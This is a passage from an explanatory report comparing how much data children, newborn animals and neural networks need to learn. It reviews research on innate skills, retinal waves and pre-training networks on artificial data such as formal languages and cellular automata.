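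But the researchers trained both the small network and the large one by gradient descent, and left evolution by selection for later work. Their measure of efficiency is the difficulty of the task divided by the number of adjustable parameters, which does not account for how many examples the network needs.

Grimmer proposes a test that would measure this for language. Networks would evolve over many simulated lifetimes, each containing no more words than a child hears, and would then have to learn languages that none of their ancestors had encountered.

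## What do newborn animals and babies start with?

Simulated selection can produce a network that performs well before any training, or one that starts badly but learns fast. Newborn animals show signs of both. Some have skills they never had a chance to practise, and parts of the brain develop very differently when researchers change the input those parts receive. To separate what is inherited from what is learned, researchers control what a young animal experiences from birth or earlier.

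### Skills and preferences without practice

Deer mice dig like their biological parents, whichever species raises them, and this is among the clearest cases of an inherited skill. One species, the oldfield mouse, digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that rises towards the surface without breaking through, while the common deer mouse digs a short, simple burrow. According to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*, mice still dig their species' type of burrow after several generations in the laboratory, and the elaborate design probably evolved through changes at only a handful of places in the genome. Some of these changes affect the length of the entrance tunnel, and others affect whether the mice dig an escape tunnel.

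Those few changes are only part of the instructions for a burrow. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* describes how all the species dig with similar rhythmic movements of the head and limbs, and comparing species reveals only the parts that differ. But small genetic changes can evidently alter a complicated behaviour one part at a time, which makes the behaviour much easier for selection to improve.

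A foal that walks within hours of birth may have practised moving its legs in the womb, but it cannot have practised balancing. Walking and digging depend mainly on the animal's body and on features of the world that hardly change, such as gravity and soil.

Newborns also have preferences. In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) moved simple patterns slowly past babies in their first hour of life. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a face than to follow the same features scrambled. This preference declined in the second month. *Faces are special for newly hatched chicks* (Rosa-Salva, Regolin and Vallortigara, 2010) reports that chicks that had never seen a face also preferred face-like patterns.

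Such preferences may contain very little information. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a model in which newborn chicks and turtles have many inborn biases, such as those for movement, sound and colour. Each bias is weak and short-lived, but a young animal that combines several can find its mother before learning what she looks like. It can then learn her appearance by staying near her.

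### Do babies know that hidden objects still exist?

The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants inherit "core knowledge", a small set of specialised systems that includes one for objects and one for approximate number. This would be general knowledge about the world, so it would be closer than a burrowing instinct to what a network gets from pretraining.

The psychologist Jean Piaget had concluded that babies do not expect hidden objects to go on existing until they are eight or nine months old, because younger babies fail to search for them. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used a test that requires no searching:

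1. A baby watches a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until it loses interest.
2. The experimenter puts a box behind the screen, where the rising screen will hide it.
3. In one event the screen stops when it reaches the box. In the other it swings through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished.

The babies looked longer at the full swing, although they had just grown bored with that movement. Baillargeon and her colleagues inferred that the babies knew the box was still there and were surprised that the screen seemed to pass through it.

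Baillargeon later got the same result with some babies of three and a half months, but other laboratories challenged the interpretation. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) found that babies look longer at the full swing even when it is possible, perhaps because there is more movement to watch. In 2000, several studies attributed the original effect to how familiar the babies were with each movement. The looking times are therefore weak evidence on their own, but other methods, such as letting babies reach for objects in the dark, also suggest that Piaget set the age too late.

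Izard, Sann, Spelke and colleagues (2009) tested whether newborns have a sense of number. They played babies at most a few days old sequences of either 4 or 12 syllables, then showed them pictures of 4 or 12 shapes. The babies looked longer when the numbers matched. In a 2014 follow-up, an overlapping group found the same effect with 3 and 9 but not with 2 and 6. If the effect is real, babies start with a rough sense of quantity that applies to both sight and sound, which is far from knowing arithmetic.

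A five-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand hours, so even a perfect version of the screen experiment could not show that object permanence is innate. Researchers cannot raise babies in a world without hidden objects, but they can raise chicks in one. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber where screens showed a single moving object. Chicks imprint on the first object they see, which means they become attached to it and later try to stay close to it.

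For four days, eight chicks saw nothing pass in front of their object. Then two virtual screens appeared and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more of the next minute near that screen than near the other. In a harder version, a screen covered the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight still chose correctly.

In a second experiment, four chicks grew up seeing an object go behind one screen and reappear from behind another. They saw thousands of these events and no normal ones, yet in the test all four waited near the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. Four chicks per group are too few to establish that the two groups behaved identically, but each chick individually showed the preference over a great many trials.

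The teleports these chicks saw would have overturned an ordinary prior. If a learner starts with odds of a million to one in favour of permanence, and each teleport is ten times as probable under the opposite rule, then by Bayes' rule it would reach even odds after six teleports. Either these chicks did not learn from hidden movements at all, or the period in which they could have done so had already ended.

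Wood and colleagues consider two explanations, an inherited bias in how the brain learns and training by the brain's own activity before hatching. Byrnes suggests a third in *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*. The superior colliculus, the visual area beneath the cortex, could keep a map of where something worth approaching was last seen and shift that map as things move. Such a circuit would work only in a world where objects persist, but it would involve no learning and no general idea of an object. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Experience does matter in other conditions, since chicks that grow up watching an object visibly jump from place to place do worse on object permanence.

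### What happens when the cortex gets different input

Auditory cortex that gets signals from the eye develops a map of the visual field. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether an animal can see with it. They operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory pathway on one side of the brain. They later trained the ferrets to go to one place for a reward after a light and to another after a sound, showing the lights only to the normal side. When the rewired side first received a light, the ferrets went where they had learned to go after a light.

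The ferrets could also distinguish striped patterns with the rewired side, though they needed coarser stripes than normal. This may mean that auditory cortex is less suited to vision, or that too few fibres reached it. Either way, a region that normally handles sound had learned to support sight, which is strong evidence that much of what a cortical area does depends on its input.

Experiments on faces seem at first to conflict. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, raised three macaques whose caretakers wore welding masks. Normal macaques develop patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. These three monkeys had none, although they had areas for other categories and a normal map of the visual field. Yet Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept ten macaques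 from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months and found that, when first shown photographs of faces and objects, they preferred the faces.

Both results can be true if the preference and the cortical patches have different origins. A crude inherited detector beneath the cortex could make a young monkey look at faces, giving the cortex the experience it needs to build a face area. A monkey that never sees a face would still have the detector but would not develop the face area. Sugita also found a large effect of learning. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, his monkeys were good at telling apart individuals of that kind but had trouble with the other kind.

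This account does not fully resolve the conflict, because the monkeys in the 2017 study did not look at faces more than at other things. They looked at hands, which had fed them and played with them. A strong learned preference for hands might override a weak inborn one for faces, especially when both are in view. The studies also used few animals and different tests, which may be enough to explain why they disagree about preferences.

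### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has run the closest comparison between newborn animals and neural networks. Wood first raised 35 chicks, each alone in a white chamber. For the first week, a screen showed one object turning back and forth through 60 degrees, and the chick saw no other object. In the second week, two screens showed the familiar object and an unfamiliar one from twelve ranges of viewpoint, eleven of them new. The chicks recognised their object from all twelve, although changing the viewpoint could alter the image more than changing the object.

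Pandey, Lee and colleagues then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine (*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, 2024). A virtual chick walked around it and recorded up to 80,000 small images in each of four versions of the chamber. The researchers trained networks on these images from scratch, with no labels. They then froze each network, trained a simple classifier on top of it to tell the two objects apart, and tested the classifier on viewpoints it had not seen. Guessing would score 50 percent. The table gives results for three convolutional networks.

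| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from the order of images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of each image | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of each image | 76.1% | about 80% |

The first column shows how much an architecture can contribute. The largest network scored 76 percent with random weights because of its convolutional design. The smaller networks started lower and gained far more from training.

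The study also tested vision transformers, which have less built in. They do not assume that neighbouring parts of an image belong together, so they have to learn how the parts relate. Training made their internal responses similar for images less than about a third of a second apart and different for other images, because successive glimpses usually show the same thing. Most of these transformers did at least as well as the chicks. In an earlier paper on the same task, *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), convolutional networks scored 7.3 percent higher than transformers trained this way.

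The viewpoints that were hard for the chicks also tended to be hard for the networks. Wood had concluded from his original experiment that the newborn brain contains ready-made machinery for recognising objects. He and his co-authors now argue that it contains a general mechanism for learning over time, and that the chicks could have learned the rest. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports another experiment that supports a role for learning, in which chicks recognised objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

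Whether the chicks or the networks used more data depends on whether we count repeated images. If a chick takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, it gets about 430,000 on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The networks' 80,000 images correspond to little more than two waking hours, and the best network's scores stopped improving at around 20,000. But training went through the images 100 times, so a network with 80,000 images processed 8 million. A network therefore needed fewer distinct images than a chick had available, but possibly more processing, and nobody knows how few images a chick would need.

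The comparison favours the networks in two other ways. First, the main classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects from eleven viewpoints, whereas the chicks had seen only one object from one viewpoint and got no labels. Networks still did well above chance when the classifier was trained on only one viewpoint, and most of the transformers tested without any labels also reacted differently to the familiar object. Second, the researchers programmed the virtual chick to keep its gaze on the object as it crossed the chamber. A real chick has to direct its own gaze, and imprinting, which is inherited, motivates it to look at the object.

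The result is good evidence that a network trained from scratch does not need vastly more visual data than a newborn animal to learn this skill. It is much weaker evidence about human learning in general, because the task has two objects and networks trained on video from cameras worn by adults did about as well as those trained in the chamber. The networks trained on the adults' video had presumably learned how the appearance of solid objects changes with viewpoint, and a network can learn that from almost any moving view of the world.

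### Training data from inside the eye

Even a chick that hatches in the dark has had some visual input. Before birth or hatching, cells in the retina fire in bursts that spread as waves, and the signals travel to the brain as signals from light later will. Each wave is a bounded patch of activity that moves along a continuous path, rather like an object. A learning rule that strengthens connections between cells active at nearly the same time can pick up these regularities.

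Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested how much a network can learn from such waves. They used a simulator with settings taken from recordings of chicks and generated up to 160,000 images. They then trained transformers with 23 to 36 million weights to give similar responses to waves close together in time. Three features of newborn visual systems appeared:

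- Early layers became sensitive to the angle of lines.
- Later layers grouped objects by shape more than by colour.
- Each layer drew on a larger part of the image than the one before.

Untrained networks had none of these features, and neither did networks that received the same images in scrambled order. The scrambled-order control is particularly important for the second feature, because it shows that the waves' presumed lack of useful colour was not enough to push a network towards shape.

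Pandey and colleagues conclude that genes need not have a central role in organising the visual system. But genes build the retina that produces the waves, and so determine what the training data are like. The experiment shows that waves and a general learner could be enough to produce this organisation, though real brains may also rely on other things. It did not test whether a network trained on the waves then learns about real objects from fewer images.

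A study of mice provides more direct evidence. In *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that for a few days before a mouse opens its eyes, the waves tend to move across the retina the way the scene will move when the mouse runs forward. When the researchers disrupted the direction of the waves, cells in the superior colliculus developed abnormal responses to movement.

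These waves are the closest thing in biology to pretraining supplied by evolution. The genome can specify a generator of examples from which the brain learns, so it does not need to encode the finished connections. The generator needs only a few settings, such as how often cells fire and how long they rest afterwards. The brain can learn from the waves only the regularities that the generator produces, such as that nearby points tend to be active together and that things move continuously.

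Activity before birth also complicates the word "innate". A chick that passes an object permanence test the first time it sees an object hidden may have inherited the expectation directly, or learned it from waves of neural activity in the egg. Both count as inheritance when we compare a chick with a network, because neither involves outside data. But an engineer would have to copy a circuit in the first case, and a data generator and a learning rule in the second.

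### How much of the brain starts from scratch?

Marblestone's proposal about rewards builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering parts. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume at first produces signals that are no more helpful than random ones. This includes the cortex, the striatum (a region involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum (which helps to control movement). In his view, only the steering part, with its fixed reactions and drives, works from birth.

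Genes still specify how the cortex learns and how its regions connect, so Byrnes is not claiming that people are born as blank slates. He also does not equate learning from scratch with learning from the outside world. In his example, a bird might inherit a circuit that recognises good song but no instructions for singing it. Every bird could then arrive at the same song by trial and error, and biologists would correctly call that song innate.

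If Byrnes is right, any useful behaviour in a newborn must come from the older parts of the brain or from learning in the womb. He cites a 2023 review in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. Rats without a cortex can still find their way around and swim to a platform they can see. Byrnes also points out that vision, language and planning use cortical tissue with much the same structure. This is easier to explain if one kind of learner has received different inputs, as in the ferrets.

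Newborn behaviour is difficult to use as evidence. Many textbooks report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, which would seem to require an inherited match between the face they see and their own. Other researchers think babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting, since flashing lights and bursts of music also have this effect. Even when a behaviour is real, an experimenter has to find out which part of the brain produces it and whether the baby could have learned it already, since by three months a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds.

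Critics question whether a brain has a starting point. A developer sets a network's weights at one moment and then trains it, but neurons in the cortex are already active while they are still growing and connecting. Critics also point out that cells in visual cortex respond to lines of particular angles in animals that have never seen light, and ask why evolution would not have given the cortex a head start if it could. Byrnes replies that retinal waves may have trained those cells. That reply is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test, because almost any early skill in the cortex could come from learning before birth. To refute the hypothesis, researchers would have to find useful behaviour that the cortex controls and that could not have been learned from earlier activity.

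We can also conclude less about efficiency from Byrnes's hypothesis than it may seem, because a cortex that starts with random connections can still have a far better learning rule or architecture than any current network.

### Two readings of infancy

Zador argues that animal behavior comes mostly from innate circuits, and he extends the argument to people by treating these circuits as scaffolding for learning. In his view, the areas of the human cortex that handle faces and language are innately prepared for those tasks, and people learn particular faces and a particular vocabulary from experience.

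Zador's argument is convincing for foals and spiders. It is weaker for vision than it was in 2019, since the experiments with chicks and networks suggest that one day of looking provides enough data to learn a good deal about objects. The monkeys without face areas suggest that a cortical area for faces doesn't develop from inherited structure alone. Zador himself calls humans an outlier, because we spend perhaps more time learning than any other animal.

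*Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) starts from that long period of dependence. A foundation model is a large pretrained network that developers can adapt to many tasks. Babies usually cannot walk until they are about a year old. The traditional explanation is that they are born too early, either because a larger head would not fit through the birth canal or because the mother cannot supply enough energy for a longer pregnancy.

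A comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species does not fit this explanation well. The events happen in much the same order in every species, so researchers can place each species' birth on a common scale. Human birth comes relatively late on that scale, when most neurons have already formed and the long-distance fibres are well advanced. Brain scans of newborns also show many of the large-scale networks found in adults, including one involved in planning and control.

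If babies' brains are mature enough to work, something else must explain their helplessness. Cusack and colleagues propose that babies spend this time on self-supervised learning, in which a learner finds patterns in its input without labels or rewards, much as a language model does when it predicts text. What babies learn is not yet connected to actions, but it gives them a good general model that later helps them learn to walk and talk quickly. In machine learning, simulated agents that first watch without acting can adapt to new movements more easily than agents trained on one movement from the start.

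The brain scans show that babies' brains process what they see and hear, but not that this processing causes their helplessness. Babies may be helpless because muscle control matures late, and they may learn a great deal in the meantime. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that macaques develop similar visual representations with a much shorter period of dependence. Learning and acting are also not completely separate in newborns. In a 1980 experiment by DeCasper and Fifer, babies less than three days old changed the rhythm of their sucking to hear a recording of their own mother instead of another woman. They had probably learned her voice in the womb, and were already using that knowledge to choose what to do.

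The two readings affect how to count a child's data. On Zador's reading, much of the preparation happened before the child existed, while the other places most of it in the first year, when researchers can measure it. Cusack and colleagues assume that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or about 1.3 million in a year. That is close to the number of images in the standard version of ImageNet, a collection used to train image-recognition networks. They estimate that babies need tens of thousands of times less data and energy than foundation models use. So even if infancy is a form of pretraining, it is far more efficient than that of foundation models, and Cusack and colleagues leave open how much of this efficiency comes from inherited biases.

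## What happens when a network is given a built-in prior?

If children need so little language because they inherit a good prior, a network with a similar prior should need less text. A prior consists of probabilities, but a network has only weights, so researchers first have to encode the prior in the weights. They usually do this by generating artificial data from the prior and training the network on that data before training it on real language.

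### A prior over simple languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, set out to make a network that expects languages to follow simple rules. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey an exact rule. One of these contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. English has a similar pattern in "under the vase on the table in the library", where prepositions and noun phrases alternate. The procedure has four steps:

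1. A program builds a rule at random from a few operations, such as putting symbols in sequence, choosing between them or repeating them. Rules with fewer operations are more probable, and these probabilities are the prior.
2. The program produces strings that follow the rule. A copy of the network trains on some of them and then tries to predict others.
3. The program shifts the original network's weights in the direction that would have helped the copy learn this language better, then discards the copy.
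4. The cycle repeats 25,000 times with newly drawn languages.

This is MAML, the gradient-based outer loop that did about as well as simulated evolution on sine waves. McCoy and Griffiths use it only as a tool and do not suggest that people acquired their biases this way.

The network with the distilled prior was tested on 56 other formal languages. A network with the same design but random starting weights needed about ten times as many strings as a Bayesian program made for this kind of problem. The network with the distilled prior came close to the Bayesian program. It took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian program sometimes took a week.

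The benefit nearly disappeared on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.6 million words parents had said to their children, then measured the networks' perplexity on other sentences from the same source. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits, measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words. The network with the prior scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of about half a percent.

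A prior should matter more when data are scarce, and a preprint by McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reports scores for smaller samples. With about 270,000 words, a small network scored 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. With half the corpus, the largest network scored 22.7 with the prior and 23.4 without it.

Training on the whole corpus instead of half of it lowered the largest ordinary network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. Judging roughly from that drop, the prior helped about as much as 13 percent more text would have when the network had half the corpus, and about as much as 2 percent more when it had all of it.

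The likely reason is a poor match between the prior and English. The artificial languages had at most ten symbols, while the English corpus had a vocabulary of about 17,000 words. The prior did help with phrases nested several levels deep, as in "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". When McCoy and Griffiths removed the repetition operation from the artificial languages, the network did worse on such sentences on average. Other effects on English were harder to predict from what the prior contained.

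### Did the network acquire a prior?

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's procedure did not give their network a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian prior influences a learner for as long as it learns, whereas this procedure sets only the starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained their network for just 6 to 15 passes through small samples of each formal language. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network kept improving on the strings it had seen but got worse at predicting new ones.

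They also tested whether the network had learned to count, using a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network correctly predicted where a string should end if it had up to 38 As, but predicted the end too early in longer strings. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian program had found the actual rule, which works at any length. The original evaluation didn't reveal this difference because it considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, which are short.

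Whether starting weights count as a prior matters little for the comparison with children, since evolution may also have supplied only a starting point. The fact that the advantage faded with further training matters more. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) offers another account of what such networks acquire. It reports that preparing a network on a single formal language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000, provided that the one language encouraged a useful mechanism such as a counter. The network may therefore have gained a few general-purpose mechanisms rather than expectations about what languages are like.

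A second comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. The perplexities support that criticism, at least for the full corpus.

### Practising on brackets and cellular automata

Pre-pretraining is simpler. A network spends a short first stage predicting the next token in artificial data, and then goes through normal pretraining on text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used formal languages for the first stage. One of these languages has many types of bracket, and every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket later. Pre-pretraining reportedly reduced the text needed to reach a given level of performance by up to a third.

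The saving is not very dependable. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with languages from four families and found that the gains depended heavily on the setup and on the random numbers used to start training. But small models that used one way of dividing text into tokens benefited consistently in most of the languages.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the brackets with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule. Each grid is 12 by 12, and each cell is in one of ten states. The rule sets a cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is a tiny neural network with random weights, and every sequence gets a new rule. Each block of four cells becomes a token, so the model reads one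 grid after another like text. To predict the next tokens, it has to work out the rule from the earlier grids.

After training on 164 million artificial tokens, the models trained on web text, mathematics or computer code. Their final perplexity was typically 4 to 6 percent lower than that of models trained from scratch. They also reached the final perplexity of those models 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, even counting the artificial tokens. The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 98 billion tokens of text. It learned 1.6 times faster than its counterpart and matched it after about 61 billion tokens, so each artificial token replaced more than 200 tokens of text. The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

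Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of a language model that use information from earlier tokens. Lee and colleagues found that resetting these layers after the first stage removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. The first stage also produced components that search for an earlier match to the current token, 22 times as many as in a network with random weights.

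Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a compatible conclusion with larger models. They tested five artificial tasks on models with up to 7 billion weights, trained on up to 100 billion tokens of text. The gains persisted, and a model with 3 billion weights needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens. But the models did not seem to have gained a bias towards grammar, and the researchers recommend designing future tasks around finding information far back in a sequence. Ordinary text also teaches this skill, which may be why the artificial stage saves only part of the training.

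### When real text works better

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compared the approach with other uses of the same amount of computation. In one test, the networks had only 100 million tokens of text, or about 77 million words, within the range for a 13-year-old. Training repeatedly on this text worked better than every artificial curriculum in the study. The benefits of artificial data also shrank as the amount of text grew, whereas Lee and colleagues found that the benefits grew when they enlarged the model and its text together. The two studies may have used different artificial data, and results vary so much with the setup that it is too early to say which pattern is typical.

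In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models first on non-linguistic data (artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music or protein sequences) and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese meant to resemble what children encounter. The best of these models reached the ordinary model's final loss with about 60 percent as many tokens. Music, the grammars and the simpler of two sets of automata gave the clearest gains.

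Despite this improvement in prediction, scores on tests of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge changed by about one percentage point or less. Training first on English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than training first on any of the other data, and was the only first stage that reliably improved the test scores in English and Dutch.

Even training first on random numbers helped slightly, perhaps for the same reason that shuffled weights helped networks learn handwritten digits. But favourable weight sizes cannot fully explain why training on cellular automata helped, because Lee and colleagues found that starting weights that resembled trained ones only in their statistics did not work as well.

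Some of the data also contain more human knowledge than a genome could supply. Veitsman and colleagues took the rules of their artificial grammars from annotated English sentences, and people composed the music. Cellular automata are a fairer test of what a child could inherit.

### Grammar that children learn from little evidence

Many linguists argue that children must inherit some knowledge of grammar, because they learn rules for which they hear almost no evidence. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. For example, English speakers accept "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", although parents do not explain why.

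In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 10 to 100 million words of transcribed speech and simple writing, then tested them on four groups of such rules. For one version of the training data, they removed the sentences that directly illustrate the rules. Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on only 10 million words of this filtered text still preferred the correct sentence more often than chance in all four groups. A network can therefore learn something about these rules with no built-in grammar and no direct examples.

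The transformers learn slowly, however. On rules about whom a word like "herself" can refer to, they rose from 53 percent correct with 10 million words to 73 percent with 100 million, where guessing would score 50. Children in an earlier study went from 58 percent at around four to 89 percent at six. On yes-or-no questions, the transformers were still near chance at 100 million words. GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text (roughly 8 billion words), scored 79 percent. The children took different kinds of tests, so these comparisons are approximate.

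Yang and colleagues then gave networks three biases and trained them on 10 million words:

- a first stage of bracket languages, which encourages nested structure;
- a pull on the attention layers towards the grammatical structure of each sentence, as identified by an English parser;
- a preference for recent words that fades during training, based on the idea that young children's limited memory helps them learn.

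The bias towards grammatical structure improved scores on broad grammar tests the most, followed by the preference for recent words. On the poverty-of-the-stimulus rules, the differences were smaller, and no bias helped with every rule. Grammatical structure helped with questions and with words like "herself", while brackets combined with the preference for recent words helped with sentences like the one about Jack. The test was limited because the study used one version of each bias and a single small corpus. But the bias that worked best relied on a parser that already encodes English grammar, so it gave the network more help than any newborn could inherit.

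### A language model that never trained on language

All these networks eventually changed their weights in response to real language or to the formal language they were learning. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, put everything into the prior instead. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model has about 300 million weights and trained on 150 billion tokens from randomly drawn artificial "languages", with no natural text at all. These have no words or meanings, and a simple program generates them:

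1. The program creates 8 to 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1, and links each node to a few others at random.
2. It gives every node a random equation that calculates its next value from the nodes linked to it, with a little noise. Most nodes change at every step, but some change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or even less often. These slow nodes create patterns that stretch over long distances.
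3. At each step, the program checks whether each of the first eight nodes is in the upper or lower half of its range. The eight answers form one byte, which can take 256 values.
4. The program continues for up to a million bytes, then draws a new language for the next sequence.

Computers also store text as bytes, one for each ordinary English letter, so the trained model can process text without any changes. Because the model never sees the same artificial language twice during training, it can predict a sequence only by inferring its structure from the earlier bytes. This makes ordinary next-token prediction a form of meta-learning. The pretrained network in the sine-wave experiment had no such clues to its task.

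Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, keeping its weights fixed. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the same as treating all 256 possible byte values as equally likely. After a million bytes, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. Part of this range comes from how text is stored. A Chinese or Hindi character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so a lower loss per byte does not mean the model learned that language better.

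A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, which a child in a talkative family hears in about six days. This setup fits Buckman's analogy better than ordinary pretraining does, because the model starts with no information about English or chemistry.

The result shows that experience with artificial patterns can prepare a network to find patterns in real text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich give no figure for an ordinary network trained on the same million bytes, so we can't tell how much text this preparation saves. The nearest comparison they report is with compression programs, which also predict data and start with no knowledge of them. On six other kinds of data, the model needed fewer bits than the best of three such programs, by 2.5 percent for DNA and up to 15 percent for computer code. On Wikipedia, it predicted less well than modern language models trained on trillions of tokens.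 Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich did not test whether the model had learned any grammar or meaning.

The model also learned a rough sense of number from numerals in its prompt. After 8,192 examples, it named the larger of two three-digit numbers 97 percent of the time when one was twice the other, but only 68 percent when their ratio was 14 to 15. People also find close numbers harder to compare. But the newborns who matched syllables to shapes had no such series of examples, so the model's prior provides less here than a baby may inherit.

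### Could such a prior pass through a genome?

The program that generates the artificial languages needs only a few types of equation and a short list of numerical ranges. It would take up a few kilobytes, far less than the 6 MB allotted to the brain. But the finished model's weights, at 4 bits each, take up about 148 MB, more than twice the 61 MB of DNA that selection protects.

Genes could therefore specify the generator much more easily than the trained network. The brain would then have to learn from the generator's output before birth, as it may do with retinal waves. Following even a short recipe can take an enormous amount of computation, as it did with AlphaZero. At ten tokens a second, the 164 million tokens from cellular automata would take about 190 days, less than a human pregnancy, but the 150 billion tokens used to train the Prior-Fitted Language Model would take more than 470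 years. These times are only illustrative, because a brain has many regions that learn at once and may need fewer examples.

Real language also had some influence on this prior, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the generator's settings according to how well the resulting networks predicted natural language. That influence was small, since choosing the best of 1,000 settings conveys at most ten bits of information. Natural selection could have done something similar if children with certain inherited settings learned to talk more easily, so the procedure is a reasonable imitation of evolution.

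### How much of the gap have built-in priors closed?

The table shows how much text, or how many strings, each prepared network needed to match an ordinary network. The two figures for parents' speech are the rough estimates derived from perplexity.

| First stage | Later learning | Data needed, compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled prior over formal languages | Other formal languages | about 10% |
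| The same | Parents' speech, 4.3 million words | about 88% |
| The same | Parents' speech, 8.6 million words | about 98% |
| Bracket languages | English text | 67% at best |
| Cellular automata | Web text, mathematics and code | 62–77% |
| Best non-linguistic data in Veitsman and colleagues | English, Dutch and Chinese | about 60% |
| Randomly drawn artificial languages | Wikipedia | not measured |

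On real language, every measured saving in text is less than twofold. If a network needed only 60 percent as much text, the gap in grammar would shrink from 1,000–10,000 times to 600–6,000 times. Even if separate improvements of this size multiplied together, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take about 14 of them, and closing a 10,000-fold gap about 18. The table may also overstate progress, because most of its figures measure how well a model predicts text, and Veitsman and colleagues found that better prediction did not reliably bring better grammar.

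These small savings are only weak evidence against the idea that children inherit a powerful prior. Researchers have tried a few generators over a few years, mostly on small models, while evolution had far longer to find a good prior. The tenfold saving on formal languages also shows how much a prior can help when it suits the task. Nobody knows whether a prior small enough to fit in a genome could suit human languages as well as McCoy and Griffiths's prior suited their formal ones.

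A more direct test would be to train the Prior-Fitted Language Model and an identical network with random starting weights on as many words as a child encounters, then compare their grammar as well as their perplexity. As a related next step, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich propose training models on real text and artificial languages together.

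## Do people still learn faster where evolution gave no preparation?

An inherited prior saves data only on tasks it suits. If people learn efficiently because evolution fitted their priors to particular tasks, they should be much less efficient on tasks that no ancestor faced. Mathematics and programming are such tasks, yet people seem to learn both from far less data than networks need.

### Sutskever's argument

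Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in November 2025 when Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, asked him why models need so much more data than people. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a great deal for sight, hearing and movement. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age is mostly at home and sees little variety. An inherited prior could explain this. He thinks it is a poor explanation for language, and especially for mathematics and programming. He said that if people learn reliably in a field that did not exist until recently, this suggests that "people might have just better machine learning, period".

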